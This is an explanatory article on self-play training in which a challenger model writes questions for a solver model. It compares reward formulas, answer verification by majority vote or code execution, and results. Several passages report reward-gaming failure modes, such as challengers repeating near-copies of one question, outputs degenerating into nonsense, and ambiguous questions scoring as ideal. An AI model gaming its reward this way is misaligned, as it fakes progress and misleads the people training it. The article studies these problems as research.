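# Self-play for calibrated question generation: how challenger and solver models are trained and how their answers are verified

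## What challenger and solver training is

Challenger and solver training improves a large language model by training it on questions that a model has written. One model, the challenger, writes the questions, and the solver, which is either another model or the same one in a second role, answers them. The training rewards the solver for correct answers and the challenger for questions near the limit of what the solver can do, so the questions should get harder as the solver gets better. A calibrated question is one whose difficulty suits the current solver, which in most frameworks means that the solver gets it right about half the time. Self-play, in which a system improves by competing with itself, is best known from game programs such as AlphaZero. Most of the work that applies it to question writing by language models dates from 2025 and 2026.

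### One round of the loop

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, prompted a small language model to make up arithmetic problems. At the start of training it wrote 563 + 247 − 189. Suppose the solver now answers this eight times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the attempts can differ: say six end in 621, one in 631 and one in 521. Nobody has supplied the right answer, so the training program takes the most frequent one, 621, as the reference answer, the answer with which it compares every attempt. (The vote happens to be right here. It need not be.)

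The six matching attempts each earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0. The pass rate, the share of attempts that count as correct, is six in eight. The challenger also earns a reward because the solver succeeded on some attempts but not all. The program then slightly adjusts the numerical weights of both models, making the six successful lines of reasoning more probable in the solver and questions of this kind more probable in the challenger. The next round starts with the adjusted models. Twenty steps into the run by Chen and colleagues, the challenger was writing 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which does not come out as a whole number.

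Frameworks differ most in whether they verify answers by vote. Among those that *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists, Absolute Zero instead runs code to check answers, and SPICE takes them from documents.

### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and is trained to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, the score long came from a reward model, a second model trained on people's preferences to score any response. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open language model, replaced the reward model with a checking function for some tasks and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The function extracts the final answer, compares it with the known one, and gives 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Test scores rose on the matching benchmarks for school mathematics, competition mathematics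 and exact instruction following. Adding the reward model's score to the function's made the results noisier, which is a reason to leave it out where a check exists.

Checking an answer costs almost nothing, but producing something to check it against costs money. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every new task still needs its own answer, test or comparable criterion, and that these are expensive in expert fields. *Tulu 3* had 29,946 prompts in all, and its trials on school mathematics went through the same 7,473 questions about thirteen times. According to *Golden Goose* (2026), specialised human experts selected and checked the material in the larger collections that followed. *INFUSER* (2026) likewise identifies the supply of good checkable data as the bottleneck of the whole method.

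Some direct evidence suggests that a fixed set of questions eventually stops improving a model. *RLVE* (2025) starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of training on about 136,000 problems. The model improved again when it trained on fresh tasks that programs generated and checked, so at least part of the limit came from the questions rather than the model's size.

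That result does not by itself show that a challenger is needed. People wrote the generating programs in that experiment, and *Golden Goose* turns ordinary internet text into checkable tasks. Chen and colleagues observe that even rewards that need no reference answers, such as those based on a model's confidence or its majority answer, still require an existing set of well-formed questions. A challenger removes that requirement, and it can also adjust its questions to the solver, which a fixed set cannot do.

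### How the rewards change the model

Most of these frameworks turn rewards into updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The solver produces a group of answers to one question, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. In the round above, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong answer gets −1.73. Two other terms in the objective stop any single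 update from changing the model too much.

The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a separate network, about the same size as the model, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory that network would need. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question and scored them with a reward model, which a checking function can replace. The challenger is updated in the same way, except that its group consists of several questions written from one prompt.

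If a solver's rewards are right-or-wrong and all eight of its answers to a question are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the solver learns nothing from the question. Training on questions that are far too easy or far too hard is therefore wasted.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation raises the weight of questions that nearly all or nearly no answers get right. With seven right answers out of eight, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65, whereas an even split gives every answer +1 or −1. The absolute values of the eight advantages still add up to more for the even split, 8 against about 5.3. Without the division, the totals would be 4 and 1.75. Half-solved questions therefore still move the solver most under standard GRPO, but by a smaller margin than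 they would without the division.

### Question-inventing machines before language models

From 1990 onwards, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built systems that earned reward for their own questions. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) describes the first, in which one network acts in an environment, another predicts what will happen, and the first earns reward equal to the second's error. Each action is in effect a question that the predictor cannot yet answer. The scheme fails when outcomes are random. If a television shows white noise, the predictions never improve, so the acting network can collect reward forever by watching it. Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to reward improvement in the predictions instead of their error. In a 1997 system, two learners bet on the yes-or-no outcomes of small computations,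 and the winner took a point from the loser. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed searching for the simplest task that the current solver cannot do, together with a modified solver that can do it and can still do all the earlier ones.

The name asymmetric self-play comes from *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017). In it, a simulated agent has two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by doing it, for instance by flipping a light switch in a maze, and Bob must then either undo what she did or repeat it from the same starting point. Bob loses reward for every step he takes, and Alice is rewarded for how much longer Bob takes than she did. Because her own steps reduce her reward, she does best by finding the simplest tasks that Bob cannot complete. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*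 (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the game to a simulated robot arm. Alice rearranges objects on a table, the new arrangement becomes Bob's goal, and she earns 5 points if he fails. After a failure, Bob also trains on a recording of her movements. Although Bob never trained on goals designed by people, he could afterwards set a table, stack blocks and solve simple puzzles.

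### Difficulty, and answers without a key

Alice had just reached the goal herself, so a solution existed, and a computer could check whether Bob's blocks lay where hers had been. But a language model can write a question that has no answer, or several, and writing the question doesn't establish what the answer is. Every framework of this kind therefore has to decide which answers are right without a human-written key, as well as keep the questions at the right difficulty.

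The two problems are linked because difficulty is usually measured by the pass rate, which depends on the reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, training rewards the solver for an error and misjudges the question's difficulty. If a question has two possible meanings, the solver's answers may split evenly between them. This looks like ideal difficulty and may continue however long the solver trains, as with the white-noise television. *INFUSER* uses a remedy close to the one from 1991. It rewards the question writer according to an estimate of whether training on the question would improve the solver's results on a separate set of problems, regardless of the question's difficulty.

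For arithmetic, Chen and colleagues reject having the challenger write the answer along with the question. Both roles usually start from the same pretrained model, so there is no reason to trust the challenger's answer over the solver's, and agreement between them is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Whether there is a better check than a majority vote depends on what Chen and colleagues call the generator-verifier gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a correct solution and checking one. The gap is wide for programs. Writing code that sorts a list correctly in every case takes some care, but running it on five lists and looking at the output is easy. There is hardly any gap for a sum, since the natural way to check that 563 + 247 − 189 is 621 is to do the sum again. Chen and colleagues therefore have the challenger write unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's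 output) for coding problems, and use the majority vote for arithmetic and algebra. The quality of the tests depends on the challenger, so a wide gap reduces the problem of verifying answers but doesn't remove it.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the term a stricter meaning that depends on the model as well as the task. They had a model write 128 answers to each problem, had a model judge them all, and kept those that scored well. The gap is the average quality of the kept answers minus the average quality of all the answers. On two mathematics benchmarks, it was zero or negative for nearly every judging method in the smallest models, including one with 7 billion parameters, so those models gained nothing from their own judgement. In larger models it was mostly positive. But when a model trained repeatedly on answers it had judged itself, the gap fell to zero within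 a few rounds and the answers grew less varied. A training loop that relies on the model's own judgement can therefore use up its source of improvement quite fast. Running a program avoids this weakness because the result does not depend on the model's judgement.

The gap takes a different form with factual questions. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. Every model learned to recognise a correct statement before it could produce the answer unprompted. After being retrained on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and the new one as correct when asked to verify. A model in that state would be a poor judge of its own answers.

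### One model or two

A single model can be both challenger and solver. Chen and colleagues keep one set of weights and change the role by changing the prompt. *Evolve on Graph* (2026) does the same for questions about a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead train two copies of one pretrained model separately, each with GRPO and its own reward. Sharing weights saves memory, but every update to one role also changes the other. Separate copies avoid this and can specialise.

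The challenger and solver start as copies of the same model, so they share the same knowledge and errors, and the challenger can hardly generate questions about what neither copy has learned. Yu and colleagues report that self-play on language tasks often stops improving early and sometimes makes the model worse. They attribute this to models reinforcing their own biases and to questions drifting back towards familiar topics.

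## How the challenger is rewarded for questions of the right difficulty

The challenger's reward for each question is a single number, which the training program computes from the solver's pass rate p. The formula for this reward determines which questions the challenger learns to write, and the formulas in use differ in which questions they reward most.

### Six formulas

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, get the reference answer by running code. Their challenger's reward is the solver's failure rate, except that a question which every attempt or no attempt gets right earns nothing:

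$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Chen and colleagues use a flat reward. For arithmetic and algebra, p is the share of the N answers that match the most frequent one. The challenger earns nothing if all the answers agree or all of them differ, and 1 in every other case:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1/N < p < 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

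For programming problems it earns 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of the unit tests. One faulty test is then enough to make an easy problem look well calibrated, because a correct program will fail it. (Yu and colleagues, who set several of these rewards side by side, give this one a formula that falls as the pass rate rises. The flat version is the original.)

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, also take p as the majority's share of the votes. Their reward rises in a straight line to 1 at an even split and falls in a straight line on the other side:

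$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, take the reference answer from a document and start from the variance of the right-or-wrong results, which is p(1 − p) and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. The reward is a bell curve centred on that maximum:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p) - 0.25)^2}{2 \cdot 0.01}\right)$$

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, work with open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer. A judge model grades each response from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that task, and the average grade ḡ takes the place of the pass rate. With the target τ set to one half, the formula is the same triangle as R-Zero's:

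$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\bar{g} - \tau|}{\min(\tau, 1 - \tau)}\right)$$

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, treat the two roles as opponents. The challenger's reward is minus the average reward V of the solver's answers:

$$r = -V$$

The table gives each reward for a question with eight attempts. The SCOPE rewards apply when the average grade equals the fraction shown, and the Language Self-Play rewards apply when each answer earns 1 or 0. A dash marks a case that cannot occur under a vote, because the most frequent answer always matches itself.

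| Matching answers out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models (vote) | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R-Zero (vote) | – | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SPICE | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| SCOPE | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Language Self-Play | 0 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.875 | −1 |

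Later frameworks have mostly kept these shapes. *RISE* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, uses the smaller of c and 1 − c, where c is the majority's share. This is half of R-Zero's reward. GRPO's rescaling would cancel the halving if this were the only reward, but RISE adds bonuses for valid and varied questions, and the halving gives them more relative weight. *WIST* (2026) rewards variance, as SPICE does, and *D$^2$Evo* (2026) gives the full reward anywhere inside a target band of pass rates. *CompassPlay* (2026) lists 1 − p as a common choice but replaces it with a reward for where a question moves the solver, an aim close to INFUSER's.

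### Which questions earn the most

The reward is highest when the solver gets a question right in only one of its eight attempts, although Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of "moderate difficulty" earn the most. One success earns 0.875, against 0.50 for four. But a very hard question often earns nothing, because all eight attempts fail. This happens 92% of the time if the solver's true pass rate is 1%. Averaged over many draws, a question with true pass rate p earns (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which peaks at p ≈ 0.26, so the challenger does best with questions that the solver gets right about one time in four. With 64 attempts the peak would be at about 6%, so measuring the pass rate more accurately would push the challenger towards harder questions.

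*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) makes the same kind of calculation for its own challenger, also with groups of eight, and finds an optimum near 0.2. It also warns that a sufficiently capable challenger can earn the best expected reward while the solver learns nothing useful.

Language Self-Play has no floor of this kind. With right-or-wrong rewards, a question that the solver never gets right receives the highest reward instead of none. This is the only case in which its formula differs from Absolute Zero's, because the update subtracts the group's mean, so −V and 1 − V have the same effect. One of its challenger's prompts asked for instructions to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. To discourage meaningless text, Kuba and colleagues penalise drift from the original model. The full version of the method also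 adds a quality score from the original model to the challenger's reward, which they introduced after some runs degenerated into nonsense.

A different weakness of R-Zero's reward is that it measures agreement among the solver's answers, not their correctness. Suppose the solver attempts a question eight times and answers 12 four times and 15 four times, but the right answer is 20. Each answer has a share of one half, so the challenger earns the maximum reward of 1. Under Absolute Zero's rule, the same question would earn 0, because a program supplies the right answer and none of the solver's answers match it.

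SPICE's variance reward depends only on p, because the formula uses only whether each answer is right, although Liu and colleagues describe it as capturing the full spread of the solver's answers. So it would rank questions in the same order as R-Zero's triangle if both used the same p. But SPICE's curve is nearly flat around the middle, with a reward of 0.99 for three right answers out of eight, where the triangle gives 0.75. Some of SPICE's questions are multiple choice with four options, and blind guessing gets two out of eight right on average, which gives a reward of 0.82. A question that nobody could reason out without the document can therefore score close to an ideal one.

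SCOPE gives the challenger the maximum reward when the average grade is one half, whether half the responses meet every criterion or every response meets half of them. In the second case, all the grades are equal, so GRPO cannot use them to favor one response over another. Kwan and colleagues justify the peak at one half by the variance ḡ(1 − ḡ), but that is the variance of all-or-nothing grades. For partial grades, it is only the upper limit.

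All the formulas also rely on a rough estimate of the solver's pass rate. If the true rate is 50%, eight attempts produce exactly four successes only 27% of the time. In *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty from 128 attempts per problem and found that about 64 were needed to come within five percentage points of that estimate 90% of the time. The frameworks here use eight or ten because every attempt takes computing time. The challenger learns from averages over many questions, so noise of this size slows its training but doesn't necessarily push it toward the wrong difficulty.

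### The argument for a 50% pass rate

Huang and colleagues motivate R-Zero's reward with a theoretical argument from *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025). The argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which trains the model to maximise its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

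With right-or-wrong rewards, the best model under this objective has a simple form. Take the starting model, multiply the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. On a question with pass rate p, the distance between the starting model and this best model is

$$D(p) = \ln\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

If p is 0, there is no correct answer whose probability could grow. If p is 1, every answer is already correct. The distance is zero in both cases, just as GRPO's advantages are. For the cases in between, Bae and colleagues expand the formula and obtain a lower bound:

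$$D(p) \geq \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

The right-hand side is largest at p = 0.5, and they conclude that half-solved questions offer the strongest learning signal.

The proof assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1. R-Zero sets its penalty coefficient to 0.01, which makes 1/β equal to 100. With that value, the exact distance is about 49 at p = 0.5, while the supposed lower bound is 1,250, so the inequality fails. The exact distance is greatest, at about 94, for questions the solver gets right 1% of the time. GRPO rescales rewards, so the coefficient in the training code is not quite the β of the theory, but the two would have to differ by a factor of more than a hundred for the approximation to hold. SPICE trains with no penalty, so the bound does not apply to it.

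A second gap in the argument is that the distance to the best model on one question measures neither how fast the solver learns nor how far the learning carries over to other questions. Shi and colleagues cite the same bound as a reason to aim for a 50% success rate, but they state that it does not prove that learning is fastest at that rate.

The simpler argument from GRPO's advantages still holds. A question that the solver answers correctly half the time changes the solver most in a single step, whether or not the advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. SPICE omits this division, so the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solver's probability of answering correctly. Only experiments can show whether a larger change makes a better solver.

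Two experiments on problems with known answers suggest that training on questions of intermediate difficulty helps, within limits. In one, Bae and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, keeping only those whose current pass rate fell inside a band. The average score on five benchmarks was 26.3 with no filter, 28.4 with a band from 10% to 90%, 29.8 from 20% to 80%, 30.1 from 30% to 70%, and 29.9 from 40% to 60%. The gain levelled off by the third band, so the results support avoiding the extremes more than aiming for exactly 50%. Filters that removed only easy problems or only hard ones did worse than no filter. One of these removed only the problems that every attempt had failed. Those problems provide no training signal under GRPO, yet removing them lowered the score by 1.4 points, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

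Shi and colleagues steered a 1.5-billion-parameter model towards success rates of 20%, 50% and 80% in separate runs. The 50% run had the highest accuracy throughout. They ran each setting only once, and the three targets are too far apart to show whether 50% is better than, say, 35% or 65%.

### When the reference answer may be wrong

Both experiments used answers that people had already checked. When a majority vote determines the answers instead, the best model in the theory is the one that always gives the majority's answer. If that answer is wrong, the bound measures the distance to a model that always gives the wrong answer, and a stronger learning signal does more harm.

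How often this happens depends on whether the wrong answers cluster. Suppose a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and the solver gives the right one with probability q. Ten votes set the reference answer, and training then moves the solver by an amount proportional to q(1 − q), towards the right answer if the vote was right and away from it if the vote was wrong. The movement is largest at q = 0.5, but there the vote is wrong as often as it is right, so the solver makes no progress on average. Below 0.5, training makes the solver worse at the question on average. Expected progress is greatest when q is between 0.7 and 0.75, where the vote is right at least 90% of the time. R-Zero's reward for a majority share in that range is only 0.5 to 0.6.

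If the wrong answers are scattered instead, so that a solver is right 40% of the time and makes a different mistake on every other attempt, its most common answer will nearly always be correct, and the case for half-solved questions is much stronger. R-Zero's formula cannot distinguish the two situations, because it uses only the size of the largest group of answers. Huang and colleagues discard questions on which fewer than three of ten answers agree, since such low agreement often means an ambiguous question or an unreliable label. But an even split between two answers passes that filter and earns the highest possible reward. When they checked the labels against answers from the stronger model GPT-4o, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, as the questions grew harder.

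### A comparison of four rewards

Liu and colleagues compared four challenger rewards on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, and averaged the results over eleven math and general reasoning benchmarks. The model scored 35.8 before training.

| Challenger reward | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Absolute Zero (1 − p) | 40.7 |
| Threshold (1 unless all or no answers are right) | 41.4 |
| R-Zero (triangle) | 43.6 |
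| SPICE (variance) | 44.9 |

The order of the rewards in the table fits the view that a reward should fall on both sides of 50%. The threshold reward, which is close to that of Chen and colleagues, scores 3.5 points below the variance reward. This is the most useful comparison in the table because it contrasts a flat reward with a peaked one. The 1.3-point gap between the triangle and variance rewards is harder to interpret, because both rank questions in the same order and Liu and colleagues give a single figure for each reward, with no spread over repeated runs.

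The 40.7 needs more caution. On all eleven benchmarks, the scores for the Absolute Zero reward are identical to those that Liu and colleagues report elsewhere for the complete Absolute Zero framework, which trains on programming tasks without documents. The figure therefore probably comes from that framework rather than from SPICE with a different reward. If so, it is weak evidence about the 1 − p formula. The comparison also used a framework that takes its reference answers from documents, so it doesn't show which reward works best when those answers come from a vote.

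### The repetition penalty

All six formulas score each question independently of the others. A challenger that finds one question with an ideal pass rate could therefore earn the maximum reward by repeating it with small changes, and the solver would practise only one skill.

R-Zero's guard is a deduction that grows with the number of similar questions in the same batch. The program first compares every pair of questions using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. It then groups questions whose average distance, 1 − BLEU, is below 0.5. A question in a group of size |C|, in a batch of B questions, receives

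$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right)$$

In a batch of 128, a question unlike any other loses less than 0.01 in reward. If 64 of the questions are near-copies of one perfectly calibrated problem, each gets 0.5, less than the 0.59 that a one-off question gets with a majority share of only 30%. If all 128 are near-copies, each gets 0.

Huang and colleagues tested the penalty for lack of variety by removing it. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average mathematics score fell from 49.07 to 45.76, and the general reasoning average fell from 31.15 to 28.73. The untrained model scores 42.57 in mathematics, so removing the penalty eliminated about half of the gain there.

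The BLEU check compares wording, so it can miss a problem that has only been retold with a different story. It also covers only one batch at a time, so it doesn't stop the challenger from returning to the same topics in every round. Absolute Zero encourages variety through the prompt, which includes a few of the challenger's earlier tasks and instructs it to write something different. In SPICE, variety comes mainly from the documents, since each question starts from a passage drawn at random out of 20,000.

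## Absolute Zero: answers computed by running code

In Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.), the challenger writes a short Python program and an input for it. The training software runs the program to get the output, so the challenger does not supply the answer to its own question. The solver sees part of the program, input and output and has to work out the rest. One model takes both roles, and training uses no collection of human-written questions or answers.

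### One program, three kinds of question

Each task is a triplet (p, i, o): a program, an input, and the output o = p(i) that the program returns for that input. Here is a tiny program of the kind a challenger might write:

```python
def f(numbers):
    return max(numbers) - min(numbers)
```

For the input [4, 9, 6], Python returns 5. The same triplet of program, input and output can be used for three kinds of question, which Zhao and colleagues name after modes of reasoning.

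In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. It cannot run code, so it has to trace the program step by step in text. The training software compares values rather than characters, so 1/2 matches 0.5, and a set matches the same set in another order. An answer of 9 − 4 should also pass when the correct output is 5, even though the solver has not done the final subtraction.

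In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output 5 and has to find an input that produces it. The challenger used [4, 9, 6], but [0, 5] also gives 5, and so do infinitely many other lists. Comparing the solver's list with the challenger's would mark nearly every right answer wrong, so the training software runs f on the solver's list and accepts it if the result is 5. At least one answer always exists because the challenger's input produced the output, just as Alice had already reached the goal she set for Bob. The generator-verifier gap is wide here, since checking an answer takes one run and finding one can take many attempts. In one example, the solver needed an input that would make a program return 1. It tried and rejected several lists of numbers, then found a correct input that differed from the challenger's.

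In induction, the solver has to write the program. The challenger receives an existing program and writes a set of inputs for it (ten in the published example), along with a short message to the solver. Python computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, and its program has to reproduce all of them. Suppose it sees that [4, 9, 6] gives 5, [2, 2] gives 0 and [1, 8, 3] gives 7. A program that subtracts the first number from the largest fits all three, but it returns 0 for the hidden input [9, 4, 6], where the right output is 5. A program that only lists the visible examples in a chain of if statements also fails on the hidden pairs. The challenger includes the message because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of pairs.

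### Checking that a question is valid

A program gives a usable reference answer only if it runs and always returns the same output, so the training software puts each new program through three checks.

1. It runs the program on the input. The program must return something and raise no error.
2. It rejects programs that use anything on a list of fifteen banned modules and functions. Some of these, such as `subprocess`, could interfere with the machine. Others, such as `random` and `time`, would make the output change from run to run. The challenger's prompt includes the list and forbids the words even in comments.
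3. It calls the program twice on the same input and rejects it if the outputs differ. A truly deterministic program would agree over any number of runs, but Zhao and colleagues stop at two to save computing time.

If a program fails any of these checks, the challenger receives −1, less than it gets for any valid question. The solver gets 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for an answer the software cannot read.

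A list of banned words gives little protection against model-written code, and Zhao and colleagues recommend running the programs on a separate hosted service instead. The repeat check can also miss programs whose output changes between runs. As published, it makes both calls in a single Python process, but Python can order a set of words differently each time it starts. A program that lists the distinct words in a sentence could therefore pass the check and then give a different answer in a later process.

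Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, measured the effect of this filtering. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in a similar loop that used only deduction questions. At the start, the model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly. With a filter that required each program to run and to give the same output twice, accuracy rose to 71%. Without the filter it fell to 0.2%, even though training still compared the solver's answers with Python's output. The challenger had filled the pool with programs whose output depended on set order, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects, and rewards based on such outputs are close to random.

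They also tried a solver reward that ignored Python's output and scored each answer by how many of the solver's sixteen answers agreed with it. With the filter on, accuracy still reached 67%, probably because a deterministic program has one right output, so correct predictions agree while wrong ones vary. With the filter off, the solver converged on a single answer whether or not it was right. In this setting, discarding bad questions mattered far more than having exact answers to the good ones.

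Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward can make up for a missing filter, but their control experiment narrows the claim. In a toy language with fifteen operators, where every valid program returns a single whole number, a solver trained on the true outputs did not collapse without a filter. Its accuracy started at 53% and ended at 50% in one run and 58% in another. Training needs questions with one definite answer, and in Python a filter provides them.

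### Buffers and the seed program

Valid triplets go into buffers, one for each kind of question. Zhao and colleagues added one triplet by hand, built on the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Before training, the starting model writes more programs from this example until it has 256 valid ones. They say the model could have started without the example.

When the challenger writes a new deduction or abduction question, its prompt includes six past triplets drawn at random from the buffers. For an induction question, it receives one program from the deduction and abduction buffers. If a step yields fewer than 64 valid questions of one type, old questions from the buffers make up the difference. Every valid triplet enters its buffer, regardless of the reward the challenger earned for it.

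Zhao and colleagues also tried starting from a richer set of programs, taken from LeetCode programming exercises. Scores on code benchmarks were higher early on but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended lower. When they sampled recent triplets more often than old ones, they saw signs that training could collapse, so they kept sampling uniformly. The programs grew more complex and more varied during training, although neither quality was rewarded.

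### A separate baseline for each role and task

Absolute Zero does not use GRPO. It updates the solver on one answer per question, so there is no group to average. (The eight attempts behind the challenger's reward, which falls as the pass rate rises, only measure difficulty.) Instead, the method compares each reward with the average for the same role and the same kind of question. Two roles and three kinds of question make six baselines:

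$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{task, role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task, role}}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that pair of task and role. Suppose that, in one step, the challenger's deduction questions earn 0.2 on average and the solver's answers to them earn 0.6. A question that earned 0.3 is above the challenger's average, so training makes questions like it more probable. If both roles shared an average of 0.4, training would make such questions less probable.

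The drawback is that the comparison does not depend on which question the solver was answering. Under GRPO, a question that every attempt gets right leaves the model unchanged. Here, each correct answer to such a question still has a positive advantage and changes the weights. These changes cancel out on average, so easy questions add noise to training instead of having no effect.

### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

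Zhao and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5, an open family of models, and tested them on three code benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The combined score is the average of the code average and the mathematics average. They compared their models with ones that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on collected problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained on 57,000 mathematics and science questions, Oat-Zero on 8,500 mathematics problems, and the best version of CodeR1 on 2,000 programming problems.

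| Model (7 billion parameters) | Started from | Code | Mathematics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 plain base | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | – | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Absolute Zero | plain base | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Coder | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | plain base | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1 | Instruct | 60.5 | 35.6 | 48.0 |
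| Oat-Zero | Math | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |

Absolute Zero raised the coder version's score from 40.2 to 50.4, which is 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best of the models trained on human data. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain base model, and when Absolute Zero starts from that model too, it scores 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero. Among models that started from the coder version, the best one trained on human data was AceCoder, which used 22,000 programming problems and reached 44.3, 6.1 points below Absolute Zero.

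A lead of 1.8 points also amounts to only a few questions. Two of the six mathematics benchmarks come from different years of the AIME, an American competition with 30 questions a year, and each benchmark counts equally in the average. Each additional correct AIME answer adds nearly 0.3 points to the combined score, so six or seven would make up the difference.

Three of the models trained on mathematics problems (Open-Reasoner-Zero, Oat-Zero and PRIME-Zero) beat the best Absolute Zero score of 39.1 in mathematics. PRIME-Zero scored 45.8 after training on 484,000 problems, most of them mathematical, but it is far behind on the combined score because it averaged only 37.2 on code.

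The plain version scores 46.8, about the same as the 46.7 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the released instruction-following model. That model's developers trained it on about a million example answers and another 150,000 items for reinforcement learning, so matching it without such data is an achievement. But the match also suggests that ordinary instruction training already provides part of the gain, and the plain run offers little to anyone who can download the instruct model.

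The rise in mathematics is the more surprising result, because every training question was about code. The plain version gained 10.9 points and the coder version 15.2. Zhao and colleagues contrast these gains with an average of 0.65 for six models trained on human-written programming problems. But four of those six started from the instruct model, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from the coder model are a fairer comparison, and they gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, each less than a third of Absolute Zero's 15.2.

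Some code scores fell. On HumanEval+, which tests writing short functions from a description, the plain 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 73.2 to 71.3 and the plain 14-billion-parameter model from 78.0 to 70.7.

The gains grew with the size of the coder model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. On Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker starting model from Meta, Absolute Zero raised the combined score from 16.0 to 19.2, while SimpleRL-Zoo, which trains on existing mathematics problems, raised it to 20.5.

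### Which kinds of question matter

To test whether the solver needs all three kinds of question, Zhao and colleagues retrained the plain 7-billion-parameter model without some of them. In another run, they kept all three kinds but removed the past triplets from the challenger's prompt.

| Training questions | Code | Mathematics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
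| Deduction and abduction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| All three, no past triplets in the prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| All three | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Absolute Zero concludes that each kind of question contributes something distinct. The figures support this for induction, which adds 3.0 points. Adding abduction to deduction adds only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance, and no run included induction without abduction. Almost all the effect is in mathematics. That is odd, because induction is the only kind of question in which the solver writes a program, so one would expect it to help most with code.

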